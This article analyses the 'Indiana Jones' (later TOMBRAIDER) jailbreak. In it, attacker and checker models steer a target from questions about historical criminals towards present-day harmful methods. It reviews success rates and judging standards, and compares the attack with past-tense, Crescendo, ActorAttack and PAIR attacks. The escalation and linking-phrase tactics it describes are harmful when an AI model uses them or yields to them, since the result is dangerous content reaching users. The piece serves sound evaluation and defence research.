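# The "Indiana Jones" jailbreak: getting harmful answers from language models through questions about history

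## What the attack is and how it works

The "Indiana Jones" jailbreak is an automated method for getting harmful answers out of a chatbot by asking it about history. The user supplies a single keyword for a harmful activity, such as bank robbery. Two language models then question a third about historical figures or events related to the keyword, and within a few exchanges they shift the conversation from what people did in the past to what somebody could do today. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and Nanyang Technological University published the method in January 2025 and reported that it succeeded in nearly every attempt.

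### Refusal training and what it leaves in place

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text includes a lot of history and news, so the model also learns a fair amount about how people have stolen, cheated and killed. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

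Refusal training affects when a model answers but does not delete what it learned in pretraining, so a model can refuse a direct request for information it still holds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) put two questions to OpenAI's o3, a model with conventional refusal training. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more like preparation for something. They argue that refusal training sorts requests into safe and unsafe by the purpose they seem to express, which makes it brittle when a user's purpose is unclear or hidden.

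*HARC* (2026) offers a possible explanation of what happens inside the model. Its experiments on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, distinguish two "directions", meaning patterns in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The first tracks whether the content is harmful, and the second tracks whether the model is about to refuse. In some layers of the network the two are distinct, so an input could in principle activate the first without the second. The researchers hypothesise that certain jailbreaks work this way, by suppressing refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. Determining whether questions about history have this effect would require separate measurements.

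### The paper and its two versions

Yuekang Li, the paper's corresponding author, told the science news site Tech Xplore that the idea came from a casual conversation about notorious villains of the past, in which the team wondered whether a language model could teach its users to become like them. The German technology site Basic Thinking (2025) also reported Li's remarks and explained that the name came from a resemblance the team saw between its approach and that of the archaeologist in the films.

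Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Indiana Jones*, described the method for the first time. The six authors then revised the paper and gave the method a new name, after another fictional raider of tombs. The revision, *TOMBRAIDER* by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. It covers six models under attack where the first version had five, and it sets out the procedure in formulas. The authors also renamed all three roles:

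| Role | January 2025 | November 2025 | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Victim | Target | Answers the questions; this is the model under attack |
| Attacker | Suspect | Attacker | Writes the follow-up questions |
| Checker | Checker | Inspector | Opens the topic and checks the target's answers |

The attack involves three language models, two that conduct it and one that is the target. The abstract of the paper's first version mentions "three specialised LLMs", which is easy to misread. Basic Thinking, for instance, reported that three models coordinate an attack on a separate target model. The revised abstract mentions two "agents", counting only the models that conduct the attack.

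For the results in the revision, Ding and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both attacker and checker. They set the checker's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero and left the attacker's at its default. GPT-4o was also one of the six targets, so in that test one model filled all three roles. They also tried DeepSeek-v3 as attacker and checker and got similar results. The attack therefore requires only a capable general model on the attacking side.

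### From a keyword to the present day

The attack proceeds in rounds of one question to the target and one answer. In the running example, the keyword is bank robbing. The checker first selects the type of historical material that suits the keyword, in this case people. It then prompts the target for famous bank robbers, a question anyone interested in the subject might ask, and the target lists names such as Jesse James and John Dillinger. The checker tests whether the list fits the keyword and tries again if it does not. For weaker targets, Ding and colleagues collected several lists and kept only the entries that the lists shared, to remove invented ones.

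In the second round the attacker picks the most prominent item on the list and asks about it in more depth, for example who was the most successful of these robbers and why. In the third round the attacker brings the subject up to date by asking how the old methods would fare against modern banks, because historical knowledge may be too old to do any harm. In the paper, an attempt counts as a success only if the answer could cause real harm in today's society, whereas some other studies count any answer other than a refusal.

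In later rounds, the target is asked for more detail. The loop stops when the target gives a harmful answer or when it reaches a limit, which is five rounds in the first version and adjustable in the revision. According to the revision, the conversation could in theory go on indefinitely, though results are still reported for success by the third round and by the fifth. A round produces about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so five rounds produce roughly 3,000, well within the 128,000 that GPT-4o can take in at once.

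Ding and colleagues write round number $n$ of the loop as

$$h_n = I(k, H_{n-1}), \qquad p_n = A(h_n), \qquad r_n = T(p_n)$$

Here $k$ is the keyword and $H_{n-1}$ is the record of the dialogue up to that point. The letters $I$, $A$ and $T$ stand for the checker (the revision's "Inspector"), the attacker and the target. In each round, the checker takes the keyword and the dialogue so far and drafts a question $h_n$ in historical terms. The attacker refines that draft into the prompt $p_n$, and the target returns the response $r_n$. The record is empty before the first round, so $h_1$ depends on the keyword alone. Each round then adds a response, so $H_1 = \{r_1\}$, $H_2 = \{r_1, r_2\}$ and so on. The attack succeeds if any response $r_t$, with $t \leq n$, is harmful.

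The formulas simplify the procedure. In them, the attacker rewrites the checker's question from the first round on, but in the authors' workflow diagram the opening question goes straight from the checker to the target, and the attacker comes in at round two. The last formula also gives the target only the newest prompt. Since the follow-up questions refer to the target's earlier answers, the target must also receive the earlier conversation, and $r_n = T(p_n, H_{n-1})$ would be closer to what happens. The authors describe each round as reducing the "semantic distance" to a harmful answer, but no term in the formulas measures that distance, so the phrase is best read as a figure of speech.

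The first version of the paper is inconsistent about which role does the checking. Ding and colleagues assign it to the Checker when they describe the experiment, but to the Suspect when they describe the attack's three modes. In the revision, the Inspector does it throughout.

### Figures, Artistic and Debate

The same loop runs in three modes, each of which opens the conversation with different material. The bank-robber example uses the Figures mode, where the questions start with what a historical person did and move towards whether it would still work.

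The Artistic mode starts from paintings, books or performances. The attacker asks the target to reinterpret or modernise a work, focusing on its transgressive elements, and then steers the conversation towards advice on imitating it in real life. If the keyword were bank robbing, the conversation might open with a heist novel.

In the Debate mode, the target has to argue a case. In the first version, it defends the actions of historical figures by pointing to their benefits for society and their possible uses today. In the revision, it defends a harmful position as a hypothetical in a formal or philosophical debate, and later questions push it from justification towards practical steps. This mode relies much less on historical fact than the Figures mode does, because the target is mostly composing an argument and only the practical steps at the end need to draw on what it learned about the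 past.

### Does the attack depend on disguise?

Both versions of the paper trace the attack to pretraining. Historical writing describes crimes in detail, and the model retains some of that detail. Refusal training is better at blocking blunt requests for it than questions that look factual. Li went further in remarks reported by Basic Thinking, saying that successful jailbreaks exploit knowledge of malicious activities that the models arguably should never have acquired.

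Ding and colleagues changed their account of whether the attack hides harmful intent between versions of the paper. In January 2025 they described the Figures mode as "disguising harmful intent as academic historical research". In the revision they criticise earlier jailbreaks for relying on hidden intentions and present their own as fundamentally different because it "does not conceal intent" and extracts knowledge from the model directly.

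The claim about knowledge is surely right, but it explains less than the paper suggests. Any jailbreak that yields accurate instructions needs a model that contains that information. A blunt request for a bank robber's methods draws on the same knowledge as a conversation about Dillinger, yet in the paper's opening example the target model refuses the first kind of question and answers the second. The difference must come from how the questions are asked.

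The bank-robber dialogue also shows how the attack conceals its aim. In the preprint of the revision, *TOMBRAIDER* by Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), the instruction to the attacker states the aim of finding out how to rob a bank successfully. The attacker then asks the target about a famous robber's success, without mentioning that aim. Elsewhere, *TOMBRAIDER* describes the third round as proceeding "under the guise of academic inquiry". The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ActorAttack, an earlier attack that also builds up over several rounds, as hiding its final harmful intention. That description fits the Indiana Jones attack equally well.

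The paper's claim has some merit if read more narrowly. The Figures mode uses no code words, garbled text or invented scene. Its early questions are real questions about real people, and the interest in the present day is plain by the third round. On this reading, each question is honestly worded, and the attack hides only where the questions are leading, for a round or two. This differs from attacks that scramble a harmful request to get it past a filter. But it still doesn't show the target the attacker's intent, and the reading fits poorly with the Debate mode, for which the paper uses the phrase "a veneer of rational inquiry".

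In one experiment, Ding and colleagues removed the short phrase that normally ties each follow-up question to the target's previous answers. They had used the phrase because they noticed that models seldom refuse to discuss something they have already written. Without it, refusals became common, at rates of 79.8% for Llama 3.2, 57.9% for GPT-4o and 21.7% for Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude that a coherent conversation matters more than obscure wording, and add that current safeguards mostly assess one query at a time and fail to account for where a dialogue is heading. This second explanation fits the evidence better than the first, because the targets had the same knowledge with or without the phrase. The researchers also write that once a model has accepted the premise of a conversation, its safeguards are less able to distinguish benign from malicious intent in what follows. A more direct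 test would give the target the final question from a successful conversation without any of the earlier rounds.

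## The authors' experiment and what its success rates show

Ding and colleagues tested the attack in twelve scenarios, each a type of harmful content: illegal activity, physical harm, pornography, financial advice, hate speech, economic harm, political lobbying, health consultation, malware generation, fraud, legal opinion and government decision-making. They tried at least three keywords in each scenario and ran at least five separate conversations per keyword, using both English and Chinese. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer.

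The scenarios differ a lot in severity. The definition of illegal activity requires a workable way of committing an internationally recognised offence. The government decision-making scenario covers any "information or recommendations relevant to government decision-making", which would include an ordinary policy brief. Neither version of the paper lists the keywords.

People judged the answers. In the first version, several reviewers worked independently and settled unclear cases by consensus, and the authors call success "a judgment call". In the revision, two expert reviewers marked each output as harmful or not, and Ding and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

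$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed, and $P_e$ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.85, which is high. But they were all researchers on the project, so the figure shows that the team applied the same standard but doesn't show whether an outsider would have.

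### Success by the third and fifth rounds

All six targets are models from 2024. The authors give an overall ASR for round 5 only. It is the plain average of the twelve scenario rates, and averaging their round 3 figures in the same way gives the middle column here:

| Target | ASR by round 3 | ASR by round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 | 76.3% | 94.1% |
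| Qwen 2.5 | 93.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v3 (revision only) | 23.6% | 100% |

By round 5, the jailbreak's success rate against GPT-4o was below 100% only in health consultation, at 86.7%. Against Llama 3.2, the rate stayed below 100% in the two scenarios where resistance matters most, at 76.2% for illegal activity and 53.3% for physical harm.

The DeepSeek-v3 results are odd because the attack seldom worked by round 3 but worked in every conversation by round 5. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 0% to 100% in those two rounds. This fits badly with the paper's first version, which did not include DeepSeek-v3 and interpreted failures within three rounds as evidence of each model's "defence priorities". DeepSeek-v3's round 3 rate was 53.4% for physical harm but only 6.7% for economic harm and for government decision-making, and its developers are unlikely to have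 restricted policy advice more carefully than violence. More likely, many of the early "failures" were harmless answers rather than refusals, but this is a guess because the authors do not report refusals for the main experiment.

### How many conversations are behind each figure

Nearly all the scenario rates are multiples of 1/15, such as 46.7% (7/15) and 93.3% (14/15). Three keywords with five conversations each would produce this pattern. (The illegal-activity rates are mostly multiples of 1/21, so that scenario probably had 21 conversations.) With fifteen successes in fifteen trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, since $0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.78$. This bound is too high, because it treats the trials as independent, and five conversations about the same keyword are not. If each keyword counts as one trial, there are three successes in three trials,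 and the lower bound falls to 29%.

The overall averages are more reliable. Twelve scenarios make at least 36 keywords per model, and 36 successes in 36 trials would give a lower bound of about 90%. Sampling chance therefore cannot explain the near-100% rates, although it does make small differences between models or scenarios meaningless. For comparison, *ADVERSA* (2026), another test of attacks over several rounds, consisted of fifteen conversations. Four of them ended in a jailbreak, according to the consensus of three judges, which is a rate of 27% with a 95% interval from about 8% to 55%.

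The figures for the two languages are inconsistent. Ding and colleagues write that they combined the English and Chinese data because the results were nearly identical. An appendix table gives GPT-4o's rates in one language. In January 2025 its caption was "ChatGPT-4o in English". The published version captions the same figures "ChatGPT-4o in Chinese", but the sentence that introduces the tables still refers to English results. The table also gives a success rate of 85.7% for illegal activity by round 3, while the combined table gives 100%. The two rates cannot both be right, because a combined rate of 100% requires 100% in each language. The error shifts GPT-4o's round 3 average by about one percentage point at most, so it hardly matters for the main result, but it leaves unclear how much of the data is Chinese.

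### What counted as a jailbreak

The authors' standard of real harm in today's society is strict, but the longest conversation they publish does not seem to meet it. In round 3 of the bank-robber dialogue, the attacker asks ten questions about how banks and policing have changed since Dillinger's time. The target describes surveillance cameras, silent alarms, time-locked vaults, faster police response, forensic techniques and long prison sentences. It mentions that cybercrime offers criminals less risk and more reward but does not explain how to commit it. It concludes that physical bank robbery has become much less feasible. The user then declares the model jailbroken and ends the process.

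A would-be robber would learn very little from this answer, which consists mostly of reasons not to try. The authors may have chosen a mild example because publishing real instructions would be irresponsible. In the first version, they introduced the dialogue as the first three rounds of five, so the original conversation may have gone further. But in the published version, they end it at round 3, having already declared success. The paper's opening figure is similarly mild. According to its caption, it shows a model going from refusal to "generating harmful content", but the content is a short list of reasons for the success of Herman Lamm, a German-born bank robber: planning, roles, rehearsals, escapes and psychology.

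Other researchers would probably have scored the bank-robber answer differently. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the harmful question. If somebody asks how to create a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model merely explains what a botnet is, the attempt fails. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scored responses from 0 to 2 on "enablement", meaning how much they help a user carry out the harmful act. Only specific, usable help gets a 2. General context and widely available information get a 1, which is the score the bank-robber answer would probably get.

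The standard used to judge success can greatly change the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open models and scored the responses in several ways. One attack translates the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored the responses by the criteria of StrongREJECT, a method that measures how useful an answer is. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers inspected only translated the request back into English.

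The StrongREJECT score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is how specific the answer is and $c$ is how convincing it is, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, which requires $s$ and $c$ to add up to more than 6.

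Ding and colleagues used human judges and required more than a non-refusal, so the problem with translated requests does not carry over directly. Could their judges still have inflated the results? A formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, helps to answer this:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

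Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. With a true rate of 60%, the measured rate could approach 100% only if the judge also passed nearly all the failures.

Using five rounds makes it more likely that a harmless conversation will be counted as a jailbreak, because one answer judged harmful is enough. If a judge mistook 10% of harmless answers for harmful ones, and these mistakes were independent, 41% of entirely harmless five-round conversations would count as jailbreaks ($1 - 0.9^5$). For that figure to reach 97%, the judge would have to misjudge half of all harmless answers. Occasional mistakes therefore cannot explain results like these. Either the attack works nearly every time, or the judges consistently applied a lenient standard. The kappa of 0.85 doesn't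 distinguish between these explanations, because lenient judges can agree with each other as well as strict ones can. The bank-robber dialogue is some evidence of leniency, but it is a single conversation. Outside reviewers could determine which explanation is right by scoring a random sample of the transcripts.

When a panel of judges scores the replies, the ASR also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used other attacks, the ASR for Claude Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one judge out of five was enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Some replies in that study opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material anyway, for instance as a list of things to recognise, so a judge who read only the first lines would have missed them.

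### What models answer without any attack

Ding and colleagues write that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 typically reject unsafe questions when a user asks them directly, but they give no rates for this. In some of their scenarios, the direct question would probably have worked. Shen and colleagues used the same twelve scenarios plus privacy, taking them from the list of prohibited uses in OpenAI's policy. They put thirty questions per scenario to each model, five times each, with no jailbreak. GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, answered as follows:

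| Scenario | GPT-4 success rate without an attack |
|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 97.3% |
| Legal opinion | 80.0% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% |
| Pornography | 79.3% |
| Economic harm | 72.7% |
| Health consultation | 47.3% |
| Government decision-making | 41.3% |
| Hate speech | 24.0% |
| Physical harm | 12.0% |
| Fraud | 9.3% |
| Malware generation | 7.3% |
| Illegal activity | 1.3% |

The average of these twelve rates is 46%. Subtracting this from GPT-4o's 98.9% would be wrong, since the models and questions were different. But the table helps identify which of the attack's successes are informative. A rate of 100% for political lobbying is almost no evidence of a jailbreak, whereas 100% for malware or fraud would be a big change from how a model responds to a blunt request. All six targets reached 100% for both malware and fraud by round 5, so the high averages do not depend on the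 mild scenarios. Leaving out health consultation would raise GPT-4o's average to 100%.

Some of these answers may not be violations. The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, leaves out specialised advice on financial, legal, medical and electoral matters. Its safety standard allows full answers on these topics as long as the model adds a disclaimer, and Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing jailbreaks that would only remove the disclaimer. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same weakness in another large evaluation, whose 160 "harmful" questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the evaluation's ten questions on political activities.

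A jailbreak's success rate can look different when compared with the rate of unsafe responses without it. Maple and colleagues sent eight open models the same harmful requests with and without single-message jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, so the first rate was already more than half of the second. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published success rates, which they attribute partly to differing definitions of success and partly to newer models.

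The comparison should also give each method the same number of attempts. If a request has a small chance $p$ of success each time, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, which grows quickly with $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their plain requests fifty times, at a setting that makes the model's output very random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. For this attack, a fair control would be five direct requests, or five rounds of persistent questioning without the historical framing. The second control would be more useful because it would separate the effect of the historical framing from the effect of carrying on a conversation.

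Ding and colleagues state that they evaluated all models "under default configurations without external modification", but in their appendix the target receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The prompt describes the target as an assistant taking part in a discussion of historical and artistic representations. People who use a chatbot through its ordinary website would not have this prompt, and it may well make the target more likely to treat a dubious question as history. The appendix covers only the Artistic mode, so the instructions for the other two modes may have been different. The experiment also needs a control that runs the same conversations without the system prompt, to show whether it matters.

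### AdvBench and the missing phrase

The authors also tried their attack on AdvBench, a widely used set of one-sentence harmful requests. The attack success rate was 86.9% for Llama 3.2, 90.4% for GPT-4o, 90.7% for Claude 3.5, 91.7% for Gemma 2 and 91.9% for Qwen 2.5. They give no figure for DeepSeek-v3. Ding and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the format of the requests, because their method expects a keyword rather than a full sentence.

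This is in one respect the best evidence in the paper, because other people wrote the requests and models rarely comply with them when asked directly. When Nguyen and colleagues sent fifty AdvBench requests without any attack, the success rate by the StrongREJECT criteria was 0% for Llama 2 and Qwen3 and 24% for Vicuna, an older model with weaker safeguards. An attack can make much less difference on legal or financial questions, because models answer them more often when asked directly. But Ding and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, how many rounds they allowed or who judged the answers.

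The experiment that removed the reference to the target's earlier answers is also hard to interpret in detail. Besides refusals, the authors measured hallucination, or invented content. Evaluators searched the web for what the target had written and counted it as a hallucination if they found nothing relevant. The hallucination rate was 63.0% for GPT-4o, 87.6% for Qwen 2.5 and 12.9% for Llama 3.2.

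For five of the six models, the refusal and hallucination rates add up to more than 100%, reaching 120.9% for GPT-4o. This is possible if a target refused in one round of a conversation and made something up in another, but Ding and colleagues do not explain what they counted. They also give no ASR for the conversations without the phrase, and no refusal or hallucination rates for those with it. The high refusal rates without the phrase make it plausible that it helps the attack, but the size of its effect is unknown. Because the hallucination rates for the main experiment are missing, readers also can't tell whether some of its successes were invented methods, which are unlikely to do the real-world harm that the authors' definition requires.

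## How it compares with other multi-turn and role-play jailbreaks

The Indiana Jones attack combines three main techniques: it asks about harmful acts as history, escalates over several rounds, and uses language models to ask the questions. Other researchers had published attacks using each technique before January 2025, and their experiments give some idea of how much each contributes.

### The past tense in a single message

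Six months before the Indiana Jones paper appeared, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested historical framing without any conversation. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, reword each one as a question about how people did the thing in the past. The target saw only that question. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the request as a success if any attempt produced an unsafe answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rates were:

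| Target | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

With Llama-3 70B as a stricter judge, the past-tense success rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4 as the judge, a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o worked for 57% of the requests.

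The future-tense questions serve as a control because, like the past-tense ones, they turn a command into a question and got 20 attempts. The difference between the last two columns therefore comes mostly from the tense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tense accounts for nearly the whole effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat historical questions as more benign. Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, offer some support for the second explanation. In successful jailbreaks, the summary of o1's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often went on to answer because the question was historical.

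Subtracting the success rate of the past tense alone from that of the Indiana Jones attack gives a rough estimate of how much the conversation and the attacker model add. On GPT-4o, where the past tense alone reached 88%, the difference is only 11 percentage points, while on Claude 3.5 it is 47. The estimate is rough because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used specific requests that the models nearly always refused when asked directly, made 20 separate attempts at each, and had models judge the answers. Ding and colleagues started from keywords, some of them in areas where models often answer anyway, held one conversation of up to five rounds, and judged the answers themselves.

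Success rates are hard to adjust for the number of attempts. If each attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 57% chance, five attempts would succeed 98.5% of the time ($1 - 0.43^5 \approx 0.985$), and 20 attempts would almost never fail. The measured rate after 20 was 88%, so the requests must differ a lot. Some succeeded on the first attempt, while about one in eight failed all 20 times. The past-tense attack worked best on malware, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where a telltale word may be enough to trigger a refusal.

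AdvBench is the closest thing to a shared benchmark for these attacks. Ding and colleagues reported a 90.4% success rate on it against GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% against the same model on fifty AdvBench requests, but they allowed 100 attempts per request. These results give no evidence that jailbreaking GPT-4o required a conversation.

The third round of the Indiana Jones attack asks about the present day, so the question no longer benefits from being in the past tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to future-tense questions for only 5% of requests, even after 20 attempts, yet Ding and colleagues report an average of 89.8% for Claude 3.5 by round 3. Historical wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the earlier rounds made the model more willing to answer, or the judges counted milder answers as successes.

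The past-tense experiment also suggests that the third round may be unnecessary. That round is meant to update old methods, but a question about the past can ask about recent years, as did two of the three examples that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave their rewording model. Such a question can get current information without a separate step to modernise it.

### Crescendo and ActorAttack

Gradual escalation has an equally close precedent in Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo starts with a harmless question about the topic and then asks for a little more each time, building on the target's latest answer. If the target refuses, the user withdraws the question and tries another wording. The researchers compare the method to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where agreeing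 to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a larger one.

Crescendo doesn't require history, but its best-known example uses it. The attacker asks first about improvised weapons in the Spanish Civil War, then about the history of one of them, and then how people made it at the time. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for testing models by attacking them, uses the same example to explain Crescendo. Another conversation in the original Crescendo paper opens with a short history of English swearing. Other examples don't involve history. In one, the attacker gets a model to write misinformation by first asking what concerns people have about a subject.

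Russinovich and colleagues used the swearing example to measure how earlier prompts affect the response to the last one. The example has three prompts, which ask for a history of profanity, a history of one particular word, and a paragraph using "it". They gave Llama 2 70B the last prompt with and without the earlier ones and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opens a refusal. The success rate was 99.9% after both earlier prompts and 17.3% after only the second. When the last prompt named the word instead of calling it "it", success fell below 1%, even with the full conversation. This is one mild example, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure, but the result is consistent with the experiment in which Ding and colleagues removed the phrase referring to earlier answers and saw many refusals.

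ActorAttack, from October 2024, is closer still. In Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, the opening example is a conversation about Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs by post, which leads towards bomb-making. The method draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that everything exists in a network of "actors", some of them human and some not. A language model lists people and things connected to a harmful request, such as historical figures, books, media and social movements. It picks one, plans a chain of topics from that actor to the request, and writes up to five questions that follow the chain. It drafts them by guessing how the target will reply, and can revise them if the real target refuses. (A later version of the paper calls the method ActorBreaker.)

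Much of the Indiana Jones attack was already present in ActorAttack. ActorAttack's historical figures correspond to the Figures mode, and its books and media to the starting points of the Artistic mode. Ren and colleagues also trace the weakness to harmful material in pretraining data and distinguish their method from earlier jailbreaks because its questions are natural and use no role-play or special tricks. ActorAttack succeeded on 84.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 78.5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The requests came from the public benchmark HarmBench, GPT-4o judged the answers, and each request was allowed three conversations, each with a different actor. ActorAttack also worked on 60% of requests to o1-preview, whereas Ding and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

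Neither version of the Indiana Jones paper cites Crescendo, ActorAttack or the past-tense experiment. Ding and colleagues call their work a "new jailbreak paradigm", which is hard to accept given how much of the approach was already in these three. Some features do look new. The user supplies a keyword instead of a full request, the target model proposes the historical figures, and the third round is designed to elicit what would still work today, whereas Crescendo's weapon example stays in the 1930s and 1940s. The Debate mode also has no obvious counterpart in ActorAttack. These are refinements of a known kind of attack, and no experiment in the paper shows whether any of them raises the success rate.

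### Why a harmful conversation can look harmless

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines why Crescendo works, using the ordinary Llama 3 8B and a version with extra training to interrupt harmful answers. The researchers trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from benign ones using the numbers each model computes while processing an answer. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary exchanges of one question and one answer.

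They then applied the classifier to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each answer the same while varying how much of the preceding conversation the model could see. The more rounds the model saw, the fewer words of the answer the classifier labelled harmful, usually with a sharp drop as soon as one earlier round was present. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose again. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the model stays in a "benign" state from one round to the next because each prompt lacks explicit harmful content. One of the five conversations was about Finnish weapons in the Winter War of 1939–1940, so the finding covers at least one case of historical framing.

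Here the signal of harm itself seems to fade, whereas *HARC* proposed that a jailbreak suppresses refusal even if the model registers the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only Crescendo, and they caution that their classifier may be detecting some other difference between short exchanges and long conversations.

Ding and colleagues' linking phrase relies on the idea that models seldom refuse to discuss their own answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a test that bears on this idea. They pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the model had written the earlier answers. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked, so the content of the conversation seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it. The pasted version is of little use to a real attacker, who would have to write the answers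 first.

Multi-turn attacks may also succeed partly because longer conversations give the attacker more chances. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this by comparing multi-turn attacks with controls that added a similar amount of text or number of questions. They found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised its aim across the conversation. Their tests covered other attacks, but the results make it less likely that the Indiana Jones attack succeeds merely because it asks five times.

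### Models that attack other models

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an earlier method that also uses one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker uses the answer and score to improve the prompt. PAIR often finds a jailbreak within twenty attempts.

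PAIR's loop resembles the Indiana Jones attack, but the target sees each prompt without the earlier exchanges. Purpura and colleagues call PAIR "iterative" because it uses earlier failed attempts to improve the next prompt but doesn't build up a conversation with the target. In Crescendo and the Indiana Jones attack, the earlier exchanges stay in the target's context and help to make it comply.

Later systems combine planning with conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes X-Teaming as coordinating separate agents to plan the attack, improve it and verify the result. *MT-JailBench* (2026) breaks X-Teaming and ActorAttack into their parts. ActorAttack starts from an actor, while X-Teaming has a model write a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for each round. If the conversation fails, X-Teaming starts again with a new strategy and ActorAttack with a new actor. The Indiana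 Jones attack has a simpler division of work, between an attacker and a checker.

These attacks usually use a strong model as the attacker. Crescendo's automated version used GPT-4, and ActorAttack used GPT-4o. But in *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 automated Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. It attacked four open models, one with 120 billion parameters, and succeeded in 69.6% of conversations. Ozmen and Majumdar used a single model to judge success and did not test whether a different judge or threshold would change the rate.

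In the same data, successful attacks took 3.3 rounds on average, out of a maximum of eight. Based on the reported totals, only about one success in eight needed six or more rounds, so the five-round limit in the first version of the Indiana Jones paper probably prevents few successes.

### Asking about a person and playing one

Role-play jailbreaks instead ask the model to speak as a character or write a fictional scene, so that the harmful content is part of the story. In *DeepInception* (2023), characters in a scene create scenes of their own, and the characters at each level contribute to a plan against a villain. The user then asks for a summary of what the characters discussed. The method needs only a template, with no second model to adapt it.

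A historical person can appear in either kind of attack. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) includes a jailbreak in which the model plays Niccolò Machiavelli, who has invented an amoral chatbot and asks it questions. The prompt ends with an ordinary modern question, so the model needs to know almost nothing about Machiavelli, who only provides a voice and an excuse. In the Figures mode of the Indiana Jones attack, the model keeps its own voice, and the attacker wants facts about the person. A defence that looks for invented characters would catch the Machiavelli prompt but miss the conversation about Dillinger.

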